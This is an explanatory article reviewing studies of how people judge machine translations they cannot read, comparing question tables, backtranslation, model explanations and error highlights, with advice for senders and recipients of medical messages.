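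One group saw the Spanish words that xCOMET had marked as wrong, coloured by severity. Another read an assessment that Llama-3 70B wrote of the translation, about 46 words long on average. A third group got a backtranslation from Google Translate. The last group got a table of AskQE's questions, 2.65 per sentence on average, with the answer from the source beside the answer from the output. Matching or nearly matching answers appeared in orange and the others in blue.

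| Feedback | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Decisions that went from wrong to right | Decisions that went from right to wrong (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Model explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| Backtranslation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 18.9% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 18.9% | 7.8% |

The columns don't quite add up, because the accuracies and the changes come from separate tables in the paper that differ slightly.

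Every kind of feedback except the highlights improved accuracy significantly. The explanations led people to correct as many wrong decisions as the question tables did, but also to change 48 right decisions to wrong ones, compared with 28 for the tables. An explanation gives a verdict that someone who doesn't know Spanish can't check. One participant praised the explanations: "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." A participant who had the question table described doing more of the work themselves: "If the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again."

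The explanations were limited by the quality of Llama-3 70B, though. Popov and colleagues showed with GPT-5.4 that newer models with better instructions find far more errors, so both the explanations and the questions might well do better today. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison.

### Tables against backtranslation

Question tables had the highest final accuracy, but their lead over backtranslation was not statistically significant. The group given tables was already 5.6 percentage points ahead of the backtranslation group before anyone saw feedback, and it finished 4.9 points ahead. Accuracy rose by 18.7 per cent from its starting level with backtranslation and by 16.1 per cent with the tables.

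Ki and colleagues also calculated a confidence-weighted accuracy, which punishes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. If $c_i$ is the confidence rating for decision $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the score over $n$ decisions is

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\frac{c_i}{5}.$$

Someone who is always right and fully confident scores 1. The score rose from 0.282 to 0.488 with the tables and from 0.188 to 0.388 with backtranslation, so the two gains were again almost the same. These results show no clear benefit from the questions over plain backtranslation, at least for single sentences. The tables might have more of an advantage for a long leaflet, where a sender would have to compare two pages of English.

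The tables' lead over explanations is also less certain than it looks. Ki and colleagues found it significant, but their margins of error seem to treat the 360 decisions in each group as independent, even though 18 people made them and some people are better at the task than others. The appendix gives wider 95 per cent intervals that overlap considerably, from 0.683 to 0.847 for the tables and from 0.631 to 0.756 for the explanations. The study also had no group that looked at each sentence twice without feedback, so a second look may explain part of every gain.

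After the task, participants rated the feedback they had used.

| Feedback | Mental burden (1 to 7) | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Would use again (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 4.94 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Model explanation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| Backtranslation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.06 |
| Question table | 4.00 | 4.39 | 4.22 |

Ki and colleagues emphasise that the tables came out best, but with 18 people per group the last three rows are practically the same. Only the highlights clearly differ from the rest. Two participants found them largely unhelpful because they appeared only on the Spanish text. The explanations got good ratings even though they led to the most over-reliance, so a sender's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions.

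### Bad translations are harder to spot than good ones

Ten of the 20 translations were safe to share and ten were not. Participants did better on the safe ones.

| Feedback | Accuracy on good translations | Accuracy on bad translations |
|---|---|---|
| None (all participants) | 0.733 | 0.509 |
| Error highlights | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Model explanation | 0.709 | 0.681 |
| Backtranslation | 0.805 | 0.622 |
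| Question table | 0.848 | 0.687 |

Even with the question table, people chose to share 31 per cent of the bad translations. People who saw Llama's explanations did almost as well at stopping them. The tables improved on explanations almost entirely by reassuring people about good translations, which is useful but doesn't protect the neighbour from bad ones.

The mix of errors probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The translations came from ContraTICO, in which GPT-4o had planted the errors. Six of the ten bad translations had altered meanings, the kind of error that lowers AskQE's scores most. Two had omissions, one had a harmful addition and one had an intensifier.

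Ki and colleagues also removed the doubtful cases. Five bilingual annotators judged 40 translations and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.449). The study used 20 on which they agreed well. All five gave the same verdict on the good translations, and agreement averaged 0.8 on the bad ones. This lets researchers mark participants' decisions as right or wrong, but a real sender will also meet translations that bilingual people disagree about.

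### Earlier studies of backtranslation

Two earlier studies help explain what senders get from backtranslation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers use a translation program to write requests in Czech or Estonian, which they didn't know. Each participant saw a screenshot of a web form, such as a hotel booking with a special request, and wrote the request in English in their own words. The program translated the text as they typed, and they could reword it until they were satisfied. Depending on the trial, they also saw a backtranslation, a list of paraphrases, highlighting on English words that the program had probably mistranslated, or a combination of these.

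Backtranslation made participants much more confident in their translated messages but did not improve them. Average confidence was 4.15 out of 5 with only a backtranslation and 2.84 with only the highlights. When native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the final translations, the averages for all the combinations of aids were between 4.12 and 4.26.

This result is compatible with the improvement that Ki and colleagues found, because they measured whether people could tell good translations from bad, while Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final message. Most of the Czech and Estonian translations were good, so there was little room to improve them, and people's extra confidence was often justified. But the result is a reason to be cautious about rewording, because seeing a backtranslation evidently didn't help people find English that translated better.

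The highlights in that study marked English words, so a sender who couldn't read Spanish could still understand them, but they were often wrong. The system's F1 score for finding mistranslated words was between 0.14 and 0.37, depending on the translation program. In many cases, participants who lost confidence because of the highlights had no reason to.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested a decision much closer to that of the neighbour's friend. They showed 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese versions, to 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, first without help and then with either a backtranslation or a quality label.

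Mehandru and colleagues created the label by converting scores from COMET-QE, a quality estimation system, into three plain descriptions. The best description was that the translation's meaning was consistent with the source, and the worst was that it missed significant parts. The group with labels had significantly higher confidence-weighted accuracy overall, but the group with backtranslations was better at detecting the errors that could do patients the most harm.

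Three bilingual doctors had rated the 28 translations and judged that nine carried at least a moderate clinical risk. COMET-QE gave two of these nine its best label and five its middle one. In the Chinese translation of a sentence about restarting epilepsy drugs, the diagnosis became "seizure of seizure" and the drug name was garbled. The bilingual doctors rated this translation life-threatening. A doctor who sees errors like these in a backtranslation can tell without a score that the patient shouldn't get the translation.

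A quality label can evidently help if the sender can understand it, but a sender who doesn't read Spanish can't interpret a highlight on a Spanish word. The doctors' results suggest that a general verdict and a view of the content help with different decisions, so a label and a question table would be worth testing together. None of these studies compared a label with a question table.

### When the recipient answers the questions

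AskQE has a model answer the questions in the recipient's place. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, June 2026) had recipients answer questions themselves. The study covers speech translation from English into European Portuguese, and it is closer to a doctor's teach-back than any of the automatic checks are.

A sender read out a request of 40 to 60 words, such as a description of symptoms for a pharmacist or an order for pizzas. One of four speech translation systems turned the recording into Portuguese text. A Portuguese speaker read the text and answered up to ten questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written these questions in English from the original request and then translated them. A bilingual validator marked each answer right or wrong and gave the translation an overall score from 0 to 100.

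The senders then rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it, and whether they would use it in real life. Attanasio and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a usability score from 1 to 5. Senders gave these ratings twice, before and after seeing the marked answers and the validator's overall score. There were 174 senders and 1,738 rated translations. About a fifth of the original senders dropped out before the ratings, so replacements who hadn't made the recordings rated the translations for them.

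| Senders | Usability before | Usability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | −0.19 |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | −0.20 |
| Native speakers of Hindi | 3.76 | 3.35 | −0.40 |

(Attanasio and colleagues seem to have calculated the changes before rounding.) All three groups had been too optimistic about Portuguese they couldn't read. Their ratings also spread out more once they saw the results, as one would expect if the results helped them tell good translations from bad ones. The Hindi speakers lowered their ratings most, probably with good reason, since Attanasio and colleagues estimate that validators scored translations of white Americans' speech almost 14 points out of 100 higher than translations of Hindi speakers' English.

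The share of correct answers predicted the final usability rating better than anything else Attanasio and colleagues tried. Its rank correlation with usability was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the validators' overall score and 0.49 for xCOMET-XL, the best automatic metric. The difference was greatest among the third of translations that the validators scored highest. In that group, going from the lowest share of correct answers to the highest corresponded to a rise of about three points in usability, while the same change in the validators' score corresponded to a rise of only 0.32. Because the researchers grouped the translations by the validators' score, however, that score had little room to vary within each third.

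The correlation of 0.63 is partly circular, because the senders saw the marked answers before giving the ratings that the answers predicted. Attanasio and colleagues reply that the senders had also seen the validators' overall score, which predicted the ratings less well. That is a good argument for using questions over a single human score, but it doesn't address the circularity in the comparison to xCOMET-XL, because the senders never saw that metric's scores.

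More importantly for AskQE, people did all the answering and marking. A Portuguese speaker who can't make sense of a sentence will get the question wrong, while a model might guess the answer, or a backtranslation might repair the fault. A bilingual validator can also accept a correct answer in unexpected words, which token F1 can't. OUVIA therefore supports using questions to measure what a recipient understood, but it doesn't show that an automatic version would predict usability equally well. The requests were also designed to include many names, quantities and other details, which suit questions with short answers.

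Attanasio and colleagues suggest 0.91 as a possible threshold for using a translation system, the average question score of translations that senders rated 4 or higher. Because 0.91 is an average, a threshold set there would reject some of those translations. It also makes more sense for choosing between systems than for judging a single medical message, which can score high and still give the wrong dose.

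### What the recipient can check

The recipient can't use the sender's table as it stands because it is in the sender's language. Ki and colleagues point out that backtranslation wouldn't help a recipient either, and that explanations would have to be in the recipient's language. For the question table, they propose writing questions from a "backtranslated source" and answering them from both that text and the output. The phrase is ambiguous, but the check can only work if one set of answers still comes from the original.

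The neighbour could do this by translating the English guidance into Spanish a second time, preferably with another program, and comparing the two versions. A mismatch would show that the programs disagree, but not which is wrong. A model could also read the original English and answer questions in Spanish, as TREQA reads foreign texts and answers in English. Both methods require the English text, which someone who received only the translation may not have.

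Recipients seem to do badly without help. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, ran an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors read messages, in Spanish and in English translation, from a fictional Spanish speaker retracing her steps to find something she had lost. They rated each translation and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant.

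In one message she writes that she stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matches a picture of a museum floor. The English translation has "Write letters and signs of many languages", which fits a picture of sticky notes on a wall much better. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture significantly more often when a translation contained a misleading error like this, but visitors with good Spanish did not. The kind of error did not significantly affect people's confidence in their choice.

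The 63 visitors with no Spanish didn't rate any kind of faulty translation significantly lower than the correct ones. This was true even of clumsy English such as "a bristle instrument", which other English speakers had recognised as odd when Xiao and colleagues tested the materials. The study could have missed a small effect, because it had so few people spread over three kinds of error. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on the translations because they had no way to check them, not because they were sure the translations were right. They think questions and answers could help, but say it is unclear whether such feedback would lead people to more accurate conclusions about a message's content.

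A study of professional translators appears more encouraging for recipients. In Picinini and Castilho's *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), four translators marked errors in English-to-Portuguese translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages, first from the Portuguese alone and a week later with the English beside it. The researchers later classified 325 of the 333 reported errors, or 98 per cent, as detectable from the Portuguese alone.

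That figure is weak evidence about ordinary recipients, because professionals with long experience of English-to-Portuguese translation can recognise the English behind a strange phrase. On a page about buying on eBay without an account, one program translated "guest" as *hóspede*, which means a hotel guest. A translator sees at once what happened, but another reader may just be puzzled. An error described as "detectable" was also not necessarily detected by everyone. Working from the same Portuguese text, one translator marked 6 errors and another marked 46.

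The 98 per cent also leaves out any error that none of the four noticed. The few errors that could be noticed only with the English text include some of the most troublesome for a reader. One program dropped a sentence telling customers they need an account to bid in an auction, and the Portuguese read well without it. Picinini and Castilho show that a skilled reader can judge a translation program fairly well from its output alone, but a recipient needs to know whether one particular instruction is complete.

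Practice may help recipients who know some of the source language. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) turned the choice between trusting a translation and seeking help into a game. The 45 participants heard French speech, read a machine translation in English, and could give up points to replace any sentence with a professional translation. A small language model then answered a question from the resulting passage. Participants earned points if it answered correctly and lost points if they had left a harmful error in place.

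Over 16 passages, people with fluent or intermediate French learned to pick out the sentences that mattered. The 13 people with only basic French hardly improved and tended to request more retranslations. They had mostly surface clues to judge by, such as an unfinished or unnatural sentence. When Han and colleagues highlighted likely errors, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 64.6 to 70.0 per cent, but the average score fell from 46.9 to 38.5 because people spent points replacing almost anything highlighted. Each group had only 15 people, so the exact figures mean little. But a clinic would have the same problem if someone went to the interpreter for every blue answer in a question table.

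Recipients given the original in their own language would still have to compare two texts, and people do this poorly when the texts are difficult. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 English speakers an English text beside a second English version. Some participants saw a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase meant to be easier to read, and others saw a version of it in which a researcher had restored lost content. Both were presented as the text translated into Chinese and back.

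For two simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher, at 5.85 against 5.27 out of 7. For two passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings were 5.23 and 5.21, even though the more faithful version had over three times as much overlap with the original's content words. People could see the original in both cases, but when it was hard to read, they couldn't use it or didn't bother to.

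The participants knew the language of both texts, so they were more like senders with a backtranslation than real recipients. Mao and colleagues also used only two texts of each kind and tested the two versions at different times, so the evidence is limited. Still, the results suggest that the good results for backtranslation in Ki and colleagues' study may not hold for a dense consent form. A question table should help by breaking such a text into small comparisons, but Ki and colleagues left out sentences with highly technical terms, so their study can't show whether it does.

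### Accept, ask again, reword or find a bilingual

If all the answers match and a mistake would do little harm, the sender can reasonably accept the translation. Before accepting it, the sender should check the source text for important details that no question covers. For example, if the guidance says to stay at home for ten days and the table has no question about how long, the sender can write one and have the model answer it from both texts.

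If an answer differs, the backtranslation may be wrong, so the sender can backtranslate with another program, which takes seconds, and ask again before changing anything. If "two days" appears in both backtranslations, the Spanish is probably wrong. If it appears in only one, the sender still doesn't know whether the Spanish is wrong, because the other program may have corrected an error in it.

Rewording is the natural next step when the English itself is the likely cause, as with an idiom or a word like "drugs" that has two meanings. The results from Zouhar and colleagues give no strong reason to expect a better translation, however, and there is a trap in trying repeatedly until the table shows no mismatch. Suppose a program mistranslates a phrase every time and the check catches the error 58 per cent of the time, as in the earlier worked example. If each attempt is independent, the chance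 that at least one of three attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.58^3 \approx 0.80.$$

A sender who has reworded a sentence twice and still sees the same detail go wrong should stop and find a bilingual person.

For doses, consent forms and anything else where a mistake could cause serious harm, the sender should do that even if every answer matches. The table gives a rough estimate of what would happen otherwise, applying the accuracies from Ki and colleagues' user study to 1,000 translated sentences from discharge instructions. It assumes that 20 are harmful, because Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 test in which Google Translate put discharge instructions into Spanish and 2 per cent of the sentences risked clinically significant harm.

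| Feedback | Harmful sentences stopped | Harmful sentences sent | Good sentences held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 11 | 9 | 242 |
| Model explanation | 14 | 6 | 285 |
| Backtranslation | 12 | 8 | 191 |
| Question table | 14 | 6 | 149 |

With question tables, a hospital's bilingual staff would have to review 163 sentences instead of 1,000, but six harmful ones would still reach patients. That number could be higher because people tend to become less watchful when errors are rare, or lower because translation programs have improved since 2019. If six is too many for a hospital, it needs someone to read all 1,000 sentences.

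The recipient has fewer options than the sender but can do one thing the sender can't: say what they understood. If the neighbour writes back "So I stay at home for two days?", the English speaker will see the mistake even though the reply was also machine-translated. OUVIA's recipients did this more formally, with a bilingual person marking their answers. This check works best for numbers, dates and names, which are short and easy to compare.

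An odd phrase or an abrupt jump in a translated message is a good reason for the recipient to ask the sender to reword it. Asking is still worthwhile when the Spanish reads smoothly. A recipient who can't reach the sender should show the original and the translation to someone who reads both languages before taking a medicine, signing a form or missing work because of the message.
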